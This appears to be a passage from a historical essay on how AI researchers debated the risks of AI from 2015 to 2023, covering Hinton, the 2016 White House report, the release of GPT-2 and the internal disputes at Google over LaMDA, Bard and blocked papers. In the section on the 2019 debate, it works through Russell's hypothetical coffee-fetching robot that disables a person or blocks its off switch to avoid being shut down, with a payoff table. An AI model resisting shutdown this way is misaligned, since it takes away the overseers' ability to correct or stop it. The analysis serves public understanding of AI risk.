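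Russell answered the sceptics with a story from physics. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had shown how much energy atoms contain, said that anyone who expected to get power from transforming them was "talking moonshine". Szilard read the remark in the newspapers the next day, went for a walk, and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Rutherford threw him out when he came to discuss it. Russell told AI researchers this story to show that the breakthroughs they thought distant could happen overnight. He said that companies were spending billions to achieve them and that, as far as he knew, nobody had proved that the problems Bostrom described were not real.

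The story shows that an eminent scientist's claim that something will never happen may be very weak evidence, but it does not show that AI was close. Szilard had his idea overnight, yet more than five years passed before he learned of a nucleus that might sustain the reaction. Forecasters had also been wrong in the other direction, promising breakthroughs that did not come, and many of them were in AI.

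Those broken promises help explain why researchers kept their distance. In *Philosophy in the Face of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Conitzer, a computer scientist at Duke University, described how colleagues reacted when Bostrom spoke at a large AI conference in Phoenix. He saw some complain on social media that the invitation gave Bostrom credibility he did not deserve. On a panel afterwards, Etzioni drew supportive laughter when he said the talk had contained no data, though he quickly added that the subject made this unavoidable. Tom Dietterich, the president of AAAI, doubted there would be an intelligence explosion and asked what experiment could test the idea.

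Conitzer traced this attitude to the "AI winters", periods when the field lost funding and reputation after promising too much. Researchers had learned to avoid anything that looked like hype, and they won respect by solving narrow technical problems. Their caution about claims was much like Fermi's. It protected the field from embarrassment, but it applied to warnings as much as to promises. Conitzer did not know how researchers could usefully study superintelligence, but he thought those who knew most about AI "cannot be complacent".

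### Hinton at the Royal Society

Later in 2015 Bostrom spoke to AI researchers at the Royal Society in London. He assured them that it would be tragic if machine intelligence were never fully developed, and asked them to consider the danger of building it without thought for its ethical design. An audience member objected that people could not even control computer worms, and would end up working with or for advanced AI without necessarily containing it. Bostrom said he was a little frustrated that some people thought control was probably hopeless while others thought it would be solved automatically, since both views implied that nobody needed to make an effort now.

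Hinton, who worked at Google, gave the keynote speech. As the conference was ending, Khatchadourian found him talking with Bostrom among a crowd of researchers. Hinton said he did not expect AI to be achieved for decades: "No sooner than 2070." He added, "I am in the camp that is hopeless."

Bostrom asked Hinton whether he meant that AI would not be a cause for good. Hinton replied that political systems would use it to terrorize people, and that agencies such as the U.S. National Security Agency were already trying to abuse similar technology. Bostrom then asked why Hinton was doing the research.

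Hinton replied that he could give the usual justifications, but that in truth "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Khatchadourian noticed his awkward smile and was reminded of Robert Oppenheimer, who led the building of the atomic bomb. Oppenheimer later said that when scientists see something technically sweet, they go ahead with it and argue about what to do with it only after they have succeeded.

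Khatchadourian then asked whether people could control an AI. Hinton compared this to asking whether a child can control its parents. He said a baby can control its mother because biology has wired her to respond, but otherwise he saw no "good track record" of the less intelligent controlling the more intelligent.

Hinton already believed part of the argument he would make in 2023. He feared political misuse and doubted that people could control machines more intelligent than themselves, but he did not yet believe that such machines might arrive soon. A scientist who expects them in 2070 or later can regard loss of control as a problem for another generation, and an earlier forecast is enough to make it alarming. Hinton's later warning about loss of control therefore came mostly from a change in his forecast.

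Hinton thought misuse had already begun, so the date does not explain his attitude to it. He gave a different reason for carrying on despite misuse: he wanted to make the discovery. It was one remark at the end of a conference, and he may have been partly joking. But Khatchadourian wrote it down eight years before Hinton's warning, so it can't be a later attempt to make sense of his past. Hinton had not hidden his views, which appeared in a national magazine. But he gave them in answer to questions, and they were printed near the end of a very long article about somebody else, so few readers would have taken them as a warning.

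### What the White House heard

In 2016 the Obama administration held workshops on AI and asked the public for comments. *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, gives extracts from the replies. AAAI wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical of superintelligence as Bostrom described it, and that "false perceptions of threat" should not curtail research. ACM's group on AI said that superintelligence was decades away and might never come. The US Chamber of Commerce argued, as Samuel had to Wiener in 1960, that fears of rogue AI rested on the idea that machines could acquire a will.

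But AAAI also warned, as Wiener had, that autonomous systems could act faster and on a larger scale than people could monitor, and it suggested that the government consider limiting their speed and scale in some settings. It said research on making AI safer was urgent. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI asked for public funding so that work on building systems that share their users' values could start early.

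The administration published its conclusions in October, in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). It reported a consensus among private-sector experts that human-level AI, which it called general AI, would not arrive "for at least decades", a view the council's technology committee shared. The covering letter called the arrival of human-level AI within 20 years "very unlikely". The committee concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy".

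The evidence in the same document was less reassuring, and it supported a wide range of dates much better than it supported "very unlikely". A footnote gave the range of expert opinion on when general AI would arrive as anywhere from 2030, then 14 years away, to centuries later. In a survey of AI researchers that the council cited, half the respondents thought there was at least an even chance of human-level AI by 2040. Richard Sutton, a leading Canadian researcher who had spoken in Puerto Rico, put the chance at 25 per cent by 2030. The council had good reasons to distrust early dates. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, had predicted in 1957 that a computer would beat people at chess within ten years, and it took forty. But the council also noted that forecasts more than ten years ahead had rarely been better than coin flips, and that recent progress had surprised the experts. On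 one test of image recognition, the best error rate had fallen from 26 per cent in 2011 to 3.5 per cent in 2015, below the human rate.

The committee's second argument, which did not depend on the date, was that the right policies for the near and medium term were almost exactly the same whether or not the fears were justified. It said the best way to prepare for later problems was to work on today's problems of security, privacy and safety, and to research longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. This is sensible for safety research, but it leaves out policies that would differ, such as whether to speed up AI research in general. The council made a strong case for spending more on AI research, and quoted the president's chief economist, Jason Furman, as saying his biggest worry about AI was that there was not enough of it.

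Most of the 23 recommendations concerned other matters, such as drones, data and jobs, and in December the White House's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016) followed up on the last of these. But several addressed the long term:

- A government subcommittee should watch for milestones on the way to general AI and report on them regularly to senior officials.
- Companies should tell the government how likely they were to reach such milestones soon.
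- The government should give priority to basic and long-term AI research.
- AI and safety specialists should develop a mature field of AI safety engineering.

The council also summarised *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper whose first author was Dario Amodei. He and his colleagues described a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase to save time, or switch off its vision so it would see no mess. Researchers could study these problems without believing in superintelligence, which partly answered Ng's complaint that there was nothing useful to do.

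MIRI called the outcome "very promising" because the council had acknowledged the discussion of long-term risk and recommended research. Bill Hibbard, an AI researcher in Madison, Wisconsin, who had signed the 2015 letter, objected. Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, mocked the officials for noting that many people compared the promise of AI to that of mobile computing. He thought the evolution of the human brain was a better comparison. He suspected that the officials were knowingly understating AI's impact to avoid alarming the public, though he offered no evidence. He thought this understatement led to weak recommendations on openness, and that the public should have a right to know the purpose and workings of all advanced AI systems.

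President Obama largely agreed with his officials. He thought it was somewhat prudent to watch for signs of general intelligence, and that if it was coming in three or five decades, "our kids, or our grandkids" would see it coming and figure it out. That view assumes the long warning that Bostrom doubted. The council's list of possible milestones included a system that could apply what it had learned from one task to another, such as from translating English into Spanish to writing poetry in Russian, both of which ChatGPT could do six years later.

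### The 2019 exchange

The pioneers debated the matter publicly in 2019. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an article on Scientific American's blog network, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and LeCun (2019) argued that people overestimate the threat of an accidental AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Evolution gave some animals that drive, they argued, but machines have not evolved. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the long discussion that followed when LeCun posted the article on Facebook. Instrumental convergence is the idea that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to seek power and to keep itself running.

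Russell answered with a toy problem. A robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. There is some chance, however small, that a person will switch it off first, and the robot has a button that disables the person. Russell called it "a simple mathematical observation" that the best strategy for getting the coffee includes pressing the button, although nobody gave the robot any hatred, ambition or survival instinct.

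Zador questioned whether this was the best strategy. He argued that attacking people is risky because they may retaliate or build other robots to protect themselves. LeCun said he understood the argument, but that it mattered only in a fantasy world where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines but stupid enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He said a designer would add a term to the objective that penalised harm, just as carmakers fit brakes.

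An example with invented numbers shows how they differ. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 point and the person switches the robot off 1 per cent of the time. The robot can leave the person alone, disable the person, or block access to its off switch.

| Assumption | Leave the person alone | Disable the person | Block the off switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the coffee counts (Russell) | 0.99 | 1 | 1 |
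| An attack on people makes the robot fail 5% of the time (Zador) | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Harming a person costs 10 points (LeCun) | 0.99 | −9 | 1 |

Russell is right about the problem as he defined it, and Zador and LeCun are right that small changes remove the reason to attack anyone. But even with those changes, the robot does best by making sure nobody can turn it off. Zador himself suggested that an all-powerful robot could put a forcefield around the switch, and Russell replied that this was one of the things he was trying to prevent. A designer who thinks of the forcefield can penalise it too. Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute doubted anyone could list every such exception, and thought commercial pressure would push companies to sell AI before it was safe enough.

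LeCun also argued that the robot would have no reason to protect itself once it had delivered the coffee. He added that people could change its objective when something went wrong, attack it physically, or build a second machine solely to neutralise it, which would win because specialised machines beat general ones. The first argument fails for a task that never ends, such as making as much money as possible on the stock market, and LeCun agreed that it would be stupid to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. Bengio inferred from Russell's replies that the defensive machines might make things worse, since they would carry weapons and could have badly chosen objectives of their own. LeCun answered that they would be more like police, with authority only over other machines.

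Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher who had helped organise the Puerto Rico meeting, asked why anyone would build machines that did not share human values. "That's what we are doing, all the time," Russell replied. Standard AI methods assume that the designer knows the right objective and can fix it in advance. He gave the example of social media systems that maximise clicks. LeCun pointed out that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks years earlier. He took this as proof that people correct their mistakes, while Russell thought it proved that intelligent people had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system.

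Both readings are fair. Facebook corrected the objective, but only after running the system on it for billions of users, and the system did not resist the change. The example supports LeCun as long as people can survive the first mistake and still change the machine. LeCun also said that existential threats have to be designed as such, and Russell replied that nobody had designed climate change.

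Russell wanted machines to be uncertain about what people value and so leave alone anything whose value is unclear. He conceded little in the exchange, except that some harms, such as pollution, are fairly easy to measure and tax. The others conceded more. Zador agreed that giving machines the right values was important and unsolved, though he thought talk of killer robots distracted from more serious issues. LeCun agreed that good objectives are hard to design, and that people must be able to update them because nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed objective. He still denied that there was a high risk of accidentally building something both powerful enough to threaten humanity and impossible to correct.

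LeCun also argued from the state of the technology. Almost no AI system in 2019 pursued a goal by itself in the real world. Developers trained each one in advance, and it then carried out its task without regard to the training objective. Until somebody had the start of a design for an autonomous machine, LeCun said, they were "arguing about the sex of angels". This described AI well at the time, but it stopped being a reason for calm once developers built agents.

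Bengio moderated, and Zador accepted much of his summary of the two sides. Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk when humanity was at stake. Fermi and Szilard had disagreed in the same way about a higher probability. Bengio agreed with LeCun that people have far more control over the objectives of machines than over those of other people, and he disliked the Terminator scenarios in the media. He thought it reasonable to expect a solution in the future, but he was "afraid that it's not clear we can for sure", and he thought it was not too early to start work. He was more worried that a greedy or foolish person would unleash a dangerous AI, which would not have to be superintelligent.

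He therefore understood the case for loss of control in 2019 and could explain it to others. He had also read a draft of Russell's book by then. Like Hinton, he thought the machines in question were "not for tomorrow". In his last comment he told LeCun that as AI systems, companies and governments grew more powerful, their mistakes could threaten all of society and leave little time to react.

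## 2018 to early 2023: arguments inside Google, OpenAI and Microsoft over releasing language models

In 2019, OpenAI released a language model in stages because its researchers feared that people would misuse it. Over the next four years, employees of Google and Microsoft also argued about whether to release language models. At Google, those who urged caution usually won until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but they lost soon afterwards. Almost nobody on either side of these arguments mentioned the risk of people losing control of AI.

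### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening sentence, it could often continue for a page in coherent prose, though it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. Alec Radford, Dario Amodei and five colleagues wrote in OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that they would release only a much smaller version. They feared that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others, and produce spam and abuse automatically. They called the decision an experiment and said they were not sure it was right.

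Over the next nine months OpenAI published larger versions one at a time while it watched for misuse, an approach it called staged release. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explained the reasoning in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from the three larger versions.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | OpenAI's reasons for releasing it | Credibility out of 10 |
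|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Researchers could experiment with it | – |
| May | 355 million | Much less risky than the full model, and many others could already train one like it | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | Little sign of misuse so far, and many good uses | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | Only slightly more convincing than the August version | 6.91 |

The last column supports the decision to release the largest model, since that model added little to what people already had. The column also suggests that most of the risk, if there was any, came with the August release.

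Some tests supported the original fears. OpenAI reported that in one Cornell experiment, 72 per cent of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real New York Times articles, although a person had selected the GPT-2 samples. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained the model further on extremist texts and got it to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and anarchism.

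OpenAI also built a program that recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's text, but judged that this was not good enough to rely on. It thought a working system would need to be at least 99.9 per cent accurate. Suppose a website receives 10,000 posts, 100 of them written by a machine, and the detector is wrong about 5 per cent of posts of either kind. It catches 95 of the machine-written posts but also flags 495 genuine ones, so about five out of six flagged posts are genuine. If it is wrong only 0.1 per cent of the time, it catches nearly all the machine-written posts and flags about ten genuine ones.

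The feared misuse did not appear during the nine months. Solaiman and her colleagues watched forums where people organise disinformation and harassment. They found some talk of using GPT-2, which they thought press coverage of OpenAI's warning had prompted, but no serious attempt to do so. They could not see what criminal groups or governments were doing, though they knew that several governments had experimented with the model.

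Many academics thought OpenAI's decision to withhold the large GPT-2 model was a publicity stunt, and The Next Web collected their complaints. OpenAI had briefed selected journalists in advance, but Matt Gardner, a researcher on language processing, knew of no researcher who had seen the model. LeCun joked that every new human can also spread fake news, and asked whether we should stop making babies. Headlines described GPT-2 as too dangerous to release. OpenAI's representatives replied that they had never claimed to know that it was dangerous, and that they were more worried about text generators in general. The digital-rights group EFF did not say whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but objected to hinting at dangers without evidence.

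OpenAI benefited from the attention, and its announcement ended by inviting readers to apply for jobs. But publicity was probably not its only aim, because it spent nine months on tests and then reported that hardly anyone had misused the model.

Jeremy Howard, who had helped develop the techniques behind GPT-2, took the question of release more seriously than most critics. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) estimated what it would cost someone else to build the model. OpenAI had trained the previous version on 8 specialised chips for a month. The new one was about ten times larger, so he assumed 80 chips for a month, which would cost about $50,000 to rent, or twice that allowing for mistakes. He argued that withholding the model would therefore stop small organisations from using it, but not a foreign government that wanted to disrupt an election.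 It would leave the targets of such an attack with fewer defences, but it would also give everyone a couple of months to prepare. Howard concluded that he did not know whether OpenAI should release the model.

He was right that others could copy it. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish his copy but changed his mind after talking to researchers. A group at Brown University published theirs, partly to show that it could be done. Szilard's plan for secrecy had failed in much the same way in 1939. Models can also leak. In 2022 Stability AI tried to let people use its image generator online before releasing the model itself, but someone leaked the model within 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

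In 2025, OpenAI wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it had treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution" because it had expected human-level AI to arrive in a sudden leap. If that were so, it said, the only way to practise for that moment was to be this careful with weak systems. Miles Brundage, who had helped plan the GPT-2 release and had since left OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting history. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, quotes him as saying of the caution over GPT-2 that "none of it" depended on expecting a leap. He suspected that the company wanted to make caution look alarmist unless there was overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

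The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage. They give misuse as the reason, and OpenAI now recommends gradual release with lessons at each step. But OpenAI's staff also saw GPT-2 as practice. They expected safety concerns to restrict publication more and more, and hoped the test would help the developers of "future powerful models".

Jack Clark, who had publicly defended the decision as OpenAI's policy director, also had second thoughts. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes him as saying that well-founded forecasts of AI risks eventually come true, but that people have a poor record of predicting when, on what scale and how badly. By then anyone could train a model like GPT-2 for about $20.

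Clark was at Anthropic by then. He, Dario Amodei and Amodei's sister Daniela had signed the GPT-2 announcement. They left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with several colleagues the following year. The GPT-2 decision does not explain the split, because Brundage and Ilya Sutskever signed the same announcement and stayed. Dario Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that the founders left because they disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about how to sell AI, not because they opposed selling it or because of Microsoft's investment. He said they preferred to pursue their own vision rather than argue with someone else's.

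### Meena and LaMDA

Google's leaders were holding back a chatbot that its builders wanted to release. Miles Kruppa and Sam Schechner of The Wall Street Journal reconstructed the dispute in a March 2023 article, which Fox Business reprinted as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube, had started the chatbot, first called Meena, as a side project around 2018. That year Google adopted seven principles for AI, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract to identify drone targets. The principles required AI to avoid unfair bias and to be "built and tested for safety". Some employees remembered Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft had withdrawn in 2016 after users goaded it into expressing support for Hitler.

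Google first described its chatbot Meena publicly in January 2020. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) reported training it on conversations from social media. It had 2.6 billion parameters, more than GPT-2. They asked people to judge whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific. In an example from MIT Technology Review, "That's nice" is a sensible reply to "I like tennis" but would fit almost anything, whereas a remark about Roger Federer is specific. Meena scored 79 per cent, humans 86 per cent and Mitsuku, a prize-winning older chatbot, 56 per cent.

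The Meena team wanted at least a limited release like OpenAI's. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager on the project until 2020, told the Journal that Google's leaders refused because the chatbot did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness. A spokesman said Meena had gone through many reviews and Google had barred wider releases for various reasons over the years. Neither named the people who made the decision.

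Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, then joined De Freitas. They enlarged the chatbot and renamed it LaMDA. They asked Google to give outside researchers access and to build it into Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used each month, and later asked for a public demonstration. The Assistant team experimented with it, but executives would not let the public try it. In May 2021 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, played two recorded conversations at the company's annual conference, in which LaMDA spoke as Pluto and as a paper aeroplane. When De Freitas and Shazeer prepared to leave, Pichai asked them to stay but did not promise a release. They left late in 2021 and founded Character, whose chatbots play figures such as Socrates. Shazeer later said they had expected to have "more luck launching stuff as a startup".

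The objections had some technical substance. LaMDA grew to 137 billion parameters, more than fifty times as many as Meena, but *LaMDA* (2022) reported that making the model larger improved its conversation more than its safety and accuracy. Its developers therefore had it produce several possible replies and trained a filter on examples labelled by people to remove the unsafe ones. They also connected it to a calculator and a system for looking up information, so that its answers would be based on known sources. Even so, users told the Journal that tools built on LaMDA sometimes recommended restaurants that did not exist.

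In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine published conversations with LaMDA and claimed it was sentient. Google said his claim had no merit and fired him for breaking its employment and data-security policies. By Lemoine's account, the company had considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its conference that May, but decided against it after his conclusions caused controversy among employees.

### The papers Google blocked

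Google also tried to stop some of its own researchers from publishing criticism of language models. In the autumn of 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led its Ethical AI team, wrote a paper with several others, including the linguist Emily Bender of the University of Washington. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?" argued that the models pick up prejudices from their training data, that these data are too vast for anyone to check, and that training uses a lot of energy (Kahn 2020, *Google's ouster of a top A.I. researcher*). It also argued that the money spent on ever larger models could go to systems that might actually understand language. Much of this was already familiar. OpenAI had discussed some of the same problems in its paper on GPT-3, the far larger successor to GPT-2 that it was by then selling to other companies.

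In *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, Simonite (2021) reconstructed what followed. Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, had encouraged Gebru to think about the technology's possible downsides, and when she told him about the draft, he replied that he would learn from reading it. The paper had already passed an internal review when Megan Kacholia, a Google executive, ordered Gebru in late November to withdraw it or remove the Google employees' names. Kacholia gave a list of objections to Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, Yoshua Bengio's brother, and told him to read it to Gebru but not send it to her. According to the list, the paper was casual and too bleak, and Google had designed its own uses of language models to avoid the problems.

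Gebru offered to remove her name if Google told her who had reviewed the paper and made the review process more transparent. Otherwise, she wrote, she would leave once her team could manage without her. She also wrote to a mailing list of women colleagues, accusing the company of "silencing marginalized voices" and calling its diversity programmes a waste of time. Kacholia rejected the offer and, partly because of that email, ended Gebru's employment immediately. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned.

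Dean told staff that the paper was not good enough, in part because it ignored recent work on making the models use less energy. He also said that Gebru and her co-authors had not followed the approval process. Many researchers found the first objection odd, since authors normally fix a missing citation by revising the paper, and the conference accepted the paper anyway. Google employees offered other explanations. One who knew the review process said resistance grew as research came closer to search and advertising, and others suspected a rivalry between responsible AI teams. A colleague described Gebru's readiness to confront people as "very far outside the norm", and Google said managers had withheld details because they feared she would spread them around the company. Simonite could not establish who had made the decision or why.

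The same quarrel led Google to suspend Mitchell in January 2021, after she used a script to search her work email for notes on incidents she considered discriminatory. Google fired her in February, accusing her of removing confidential documents. Her lawyers said she lost her job after raising concerns about race and gender equity. By the time she was fired, more than 5,300 people, over 2,200 of them Google employees, had signed a letter protesting Gebru's treatment. Critics later complained that Hinton, who worked at Google at the time, had not backed Gebru.

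Gebru's manner does not seem to be the whole explanation, because another researcher also had trouble. Nicholas Carlini complained that Google's lawyers had altered another paper on language models, published after Gebru left, to play down the problems it reported and remove references to the company's own technology. He compared this to "Big Brother stepping in".

El Mahdi El Mhamdi, a professor who worked part-time at Google, had a similar experience, which The New York Times described in an April 2023 article republished by Communications Today as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. El Mhamdi wrote a paper using mathematical theorems to argue that the largest models are more vulnerable to cyberattacks and pose unusual privacy risks, because they have probably learned from private data. In January 2022 Google's reviewers asked for substantial changes, although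 a presentation to executives later warned of similar privacy problems. He refused to make the changes and published the paper through École Polytechnique, his university in France. He resigned in 2023, citing "research censorship", and said that companies were deploying modern AI prematurely.

These researchers did not censor themselves, but colleagues who saw what happened to them had a reason to do so. El Mhamdi could still publish because he had a second job.

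### Microsoft's ethics staff

Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and planned to build OpenAI's technology into its search engine, Bing. Around May 2022, according to Communications Today, ethicists and other employees warned in several documents that a chatbot using this technology could flood Facebook groups with disinformation, weaken critical thinking and erode "the factual foundation of modern society". Some thought a search engine was a particularly bad place for a system that made things up.

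Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, decided that summer that the technology was ready and pushed every product team to use it. The company had an Office of Responsible AI, led by Natasha Crampton, but five current and former employees said Microsoft did not consistently enforce its guidelines. Three people who had worked on the chatbot said ethics experts could not find out what data OpenAI had trained it on. Crampton replied that key people had access to the data, and that linking the chatbot to search results had made it more accurate.

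In October 2022 Microsoft moved most members of Ethics and Society, one of its largest ethics teams, to other groups. The few who remained joined the daily meetings on Bing. After the chatbot came out in February 2023, they recorded their continuing worries that users might depend on it too much, believe its errors or mistake it for a human. Microsoft laid them off in mid-March. Crampton said hundreds of employees still worked on ethics.

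Soon after the chatbot's release, some users reported unhinged replies, and Microsoft limited the length of conversations. The ethics staff had correctly expected problems with accuracy, but a few weeks of use could not show whether the chatbot was weakening anyone's critical thinking. Nadella made his decision and Microsoft broke up most of the team before ChatGPT appeared, so panic about a rival's success can't explain either move.

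### ChatGPT and the cost of waiting

In early November 2022 Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice-president of research at Google, told the Associated Press that the company was being careful because it did not, at that stage, want to let people mass-produce text and images "without any controls". He did not think it would be responsible for Google to be "the people driving that" (O'Brien 2023, *Google’s scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle*). Four weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT free to anyone with an internet connection. By the following spring it had an estimated 100 million monthly users.

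Before ChatGPT came out, Google had lost little by refusing to release LaMDA. Almost nobody outside the company had seen what the chatbot could do, and people who wanted to look something up still used Google. Releasing it could have caused a scandal that damaged the search business, which supplied most of its parent company's nearly $283 billion in revenue in 2022. After ChatGPT, delay gave competitors time to win users, perhaps including people who would otherwise have searched on Google.

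Google's waiting also did less to protect the public once OpenAI had released a chatbot. While both companies held back, most people had no access to a fluent chatbot that invented facts. After the release, Google could decline to add another, but it could not keep the technology away from anyone. Even an executive who cared only about the public would have had less reason to wait.

In March 2023, Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, wrote in an email to colleagues that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long run, sometimes by a matter of weeks, and that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry about "things that can be fixed later". This argument is much less persuasive when a product could cause harm that people cannot undo, and it assumes that somebody will go back and fix the problems that can be fixed.

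Google also changed its rules. In a presentation seen by The New York Times, it described a "Green Lane" for approving AI products faster and said it would "recalibrate" the risk it was willing to accept. Altman commented on Twitter that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase", and promised that OpenAI would accept less and less risk as its models grew more powerful. Meanwhile, Hassabis, whose laboratory Google owned, was telling TIME that AI companies should be more careful because they would soon be able to build tools that could deeply damage civilisation.

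### The review of Bard

After ChatGPT came out, Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, told the executives on its review council that Pichai was pushing hard to release the company's AI. Jen Gennai, who directed the Responsible Innovation group, attended the meeting. In a recording that The New York Times reviewed, she summarized Walker's message for her staff: this was the company's priority, so "What are your concerns? Let's get in line." Some executives said they would still maintain safety standards.

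Gennai's group had already recorded concerns that chatbots could give false information, hurt people who became emotionally attached to them, and help users harass others on a large scale. In March 2023 two of her reviewers assessed Bard, Google's new chatbot, which was based partly on LaMDA. They thought it made inaccurate and dangerous statements and was not ready despite its safeguards, and recommended blocking its release.

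Two people familiar with the process said that Gennai then removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Gennai replied that the reviewers were not supposed to say whether Bard should go ahead, because it was an experiment, and that she had corrected mistaken assumptions and "actually added more risks and harms". Only a comparison of the two versions of the document could settle whether she played down the risks.

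Google released Bard to a limited number of users on 21 March and said it had begun with a limited experiment because of these internal debates. Gennai said that further training and warnings to users had made the chatbot safer. Executives who read a review without the recommendation would not have learned from the review that the people assigned to examine Bard wanted to stop it, regardless of any changes Gennai made to the list of risks.

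### What the disputes were about

Different groups urged caution at different times, but their concerns varied much less. At Google, executives held back LaMDA while its engineers pressed for release. Two years later, executives were pressing for release and reviewers objected.

| Dispute | Who raised the objections | What they objected to |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI's own researchers | Fake news, impersonation, spam, abuse and bias |
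| Meena and LaMDA | Google's executives | Unsafe and unfair replies, falsehoods, harm to Google's reputation and search business |
| "Stochastic Parrots" | Gebru, Mitchell and their co-authors | Bias, energy use, unchecked data, neglect of other research |
| El Mhamdi's paper | El Mhamdi | Weak security and loss of privacy |
| Bing | Microsoft's ethics staff and others | Disinformation, errors, overdependence |
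| Bard | Two Google reviewers | Inaccurate and dangerous statements |

Loss of control does not appear in the table. Reporters may have left out remarks about it, but Google defined safety in its own account of LaMDA as preventing things like harmful suggestions and unfair bias. Gebru wrote in 2016 that she was worried about groupthink and arrogance among AI researchers, not about "machines taking over the world". OpenAI's staff came closest to raising the subject, since they saw GPT-2 as practice for more powerful systems, but the dangers they listed were all forms of misuse or bias.

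A reviewer deciding whether to release Bard was right to think about false medical advice before superintelligence. GPT-2 and LaMDA produced text on request and could not do much else, so neither was likely to escape human control. In 2019, LeCun had made the same point about AI systems in general.

But the disputes were nearly all about releasing models, and the people who feared loss of control also had reason to ask whether companies should build larger ones. Google refused to release Meena and then helped its developers make it fifty times larger. In the GPT-2 announcement, Radford, Amodei and their colleagues ruled out controlling the underlying research because this would be impossible "without slowing down the progress of AI as a whole". Gebru and her co-authors did ask in their paper's title whether language models could be too big, but not because they feared losing control of them.

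### Google's restraint

The novelist Robin Sloan, who tried a writing tool based on LaMDA, found it of little use but thought Google was being "thoughtful and cautious". The Bing chatbot's early troubles lent some support to his view, and Kruppa and Schechner wrote that Google's approach "could prove to be prudent". Pichai reminded employees that some of the company's most successful products had not been first but had earned users' trust over time. Hinton also later praised Google's conduct.

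Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who was then at Google, remembers the company's reluctance to release LaMDA as timidity. In ITPro's *‘LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT’*, he says that about half the people at Google were "brutal skeptics" who thought LaMDA would never be safe, would always invent facts and would undermine the search business. The other half thought it was the future of search. "We were desperate to try and ship it," he says. He left to start his own AI company and now runs AI at Microsoft, so he has an interest in this version of events. The sceptics he describes were worried about both safety and business, as were the executives in the Journal's account. These concerns are hard to separate at a search company, because wrong answers harm the people who believe them and also drive away users.

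Google's behaviour after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is better evidence of its motives than anyone's description of them. LaMDA had become somewhat safer and more accurate, but it still invented facts. Google told the Journal that it wanted to release Bard to testers despite its imperfections because there was so much excitement. Its earlier caution had therefore depended at least partly on the absence of a competitor. The caution could still have been sincere, because ChatGPT had also reduced the good that Google could do by waiting.

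The blocked papers are harder to defend as responsible restraint. A company worried about the effects of language models on the public would have had good reason to want Gebru's and El Mhamdi's criticisms examined. Keeping them internal made more sense as a way to protect its reputation. OpenAI had kept GPT-2 from the public while still letting four outside research groups look for dangers in it. De Freitas and Shazeer had asked Google to let outside researchers use their chatbot, but executives refused.

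## 2022 to 2023: how Hinton and Bengio changed their minds and went public

By 2019 Hinton and Bengio both understood the argument that humans could lose control of advanced AI, but both thought such AI was decades away or more. In the first half of 2023 they decided it might be only five to twenty years away, and they told the public they were worried. Each has since explained the change many times. These explanations are most of the evidence for when the two men came to believe in the danger, and they sometimes conflict with one another or with the men's earlier statements.

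### PaLM and the joke

In 2022 Google had a language model called PaLM, which was larger than LaMDA, and Hinton found that it could explain why a joke was funny. In *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI*, a PBS interview from 9 May 2023, he said he had been using this as "a kind of litmus test" of whether such systems understood anything, and that he was slightly shocked when PaLM passed.

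A test someone sets beforehand is better evidence than one they choose after seeing the result. But Hinton did not say which jokes he had tried or how often PaLM failed, and the large part of the internet used to train PaLM includes many explanations of jokes.

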